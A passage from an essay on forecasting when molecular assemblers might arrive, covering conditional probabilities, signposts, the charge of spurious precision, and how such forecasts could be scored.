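The remaining 31% is the probability of arrival after 2200. There is no median date because "never" has a probability of 53%. The table assumes people keep trying. If they might give up, or find a better way to make the same products, the probability of "never" should be larger.

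The forecast should then include its conditions. This forecast assumes sustained effort by a serious scientific field, which assemblers don't have, so figures based on current funding would be much lower. The forecast should also give separate figures for the cases where transformative AI does and doesn't arrive first, as Snodin's estimates did for advanced nanotechnology. A reader who disagrees about AI can then change that part and keep the rest.

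Finally, the forecaster should name events that would raise the numbers and events that would lower them. For assemblers, reliable placement by 2035 or a large government programme would raise them, while proof that most of the necessary reactions go wrong would lower them. Muehlhauser's list for AI included an end to Moore's law, a shortage of easy discoveries, and a decision not to proceed because of safety concerns. It also included a tipping point in incentives, where a technology becomes good enough that even small improvements are worth a lot of money. By 2016, he thought AI might already have reached that point.

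### Are such numbers falsely precise?

The philosopher of science John D. Norton complains of "spurious precision" in much of this kind of reasoning, including Laplace's rule. In his view, the facts of a case have to justify any probability, and a precise probability needs precise facts. Otherwise the number may come from the method instead of the world. The assembler figures are open to this objection, because no fact about chemistry justifies using $b=299$ instead of 99.

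The usual argument for giving an estimate anyway is that people act on one whether or not they state it. Suppose a funder can spend $10 million on preparations that would be worth $1 billion if assemblers arrive by 2050 and nothing otherwise. If money is the only consideration, the preparations are worth funding when the chance is above 1%. A funder who won't give a number still has to decide, and turning the project down amounts to treating the chance as less than 1%. If the funder doesn't state that judgement, nobody can question its assumptions or score it later.

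This is a good argument for giving a number, but it doesn't justify giving an exact one. Davidson thought only the first significant figure of his results was meaningful. For assemblers by 2050, the calculations that count in years and start from a 50% chance of feasibility give probabilities from 0.4%, with little research effort, to almost 8%. The funder's threshold of 1% falls inside that range, so this method can't settle the decision. If the threshold were 20%, every figure in the range would lead to the same choice.

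Scoring is also harder than the reply suggests. If no assembler exists in 2050, forecasts of 0.4% and 8% will both receive tiny penalties, so the result will hardly show which was better. *Measure is unceasing* (2023) describes a more informative test, which applies Laplace's rule to 206 unsolved mathematical conjectures and will compare its predictions with the number settled after a few years. Davidson suggested a test closer to the present problem, in which a researcher could list the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important, apply Davidson's method to each, and see whether it would have been well calibrated.
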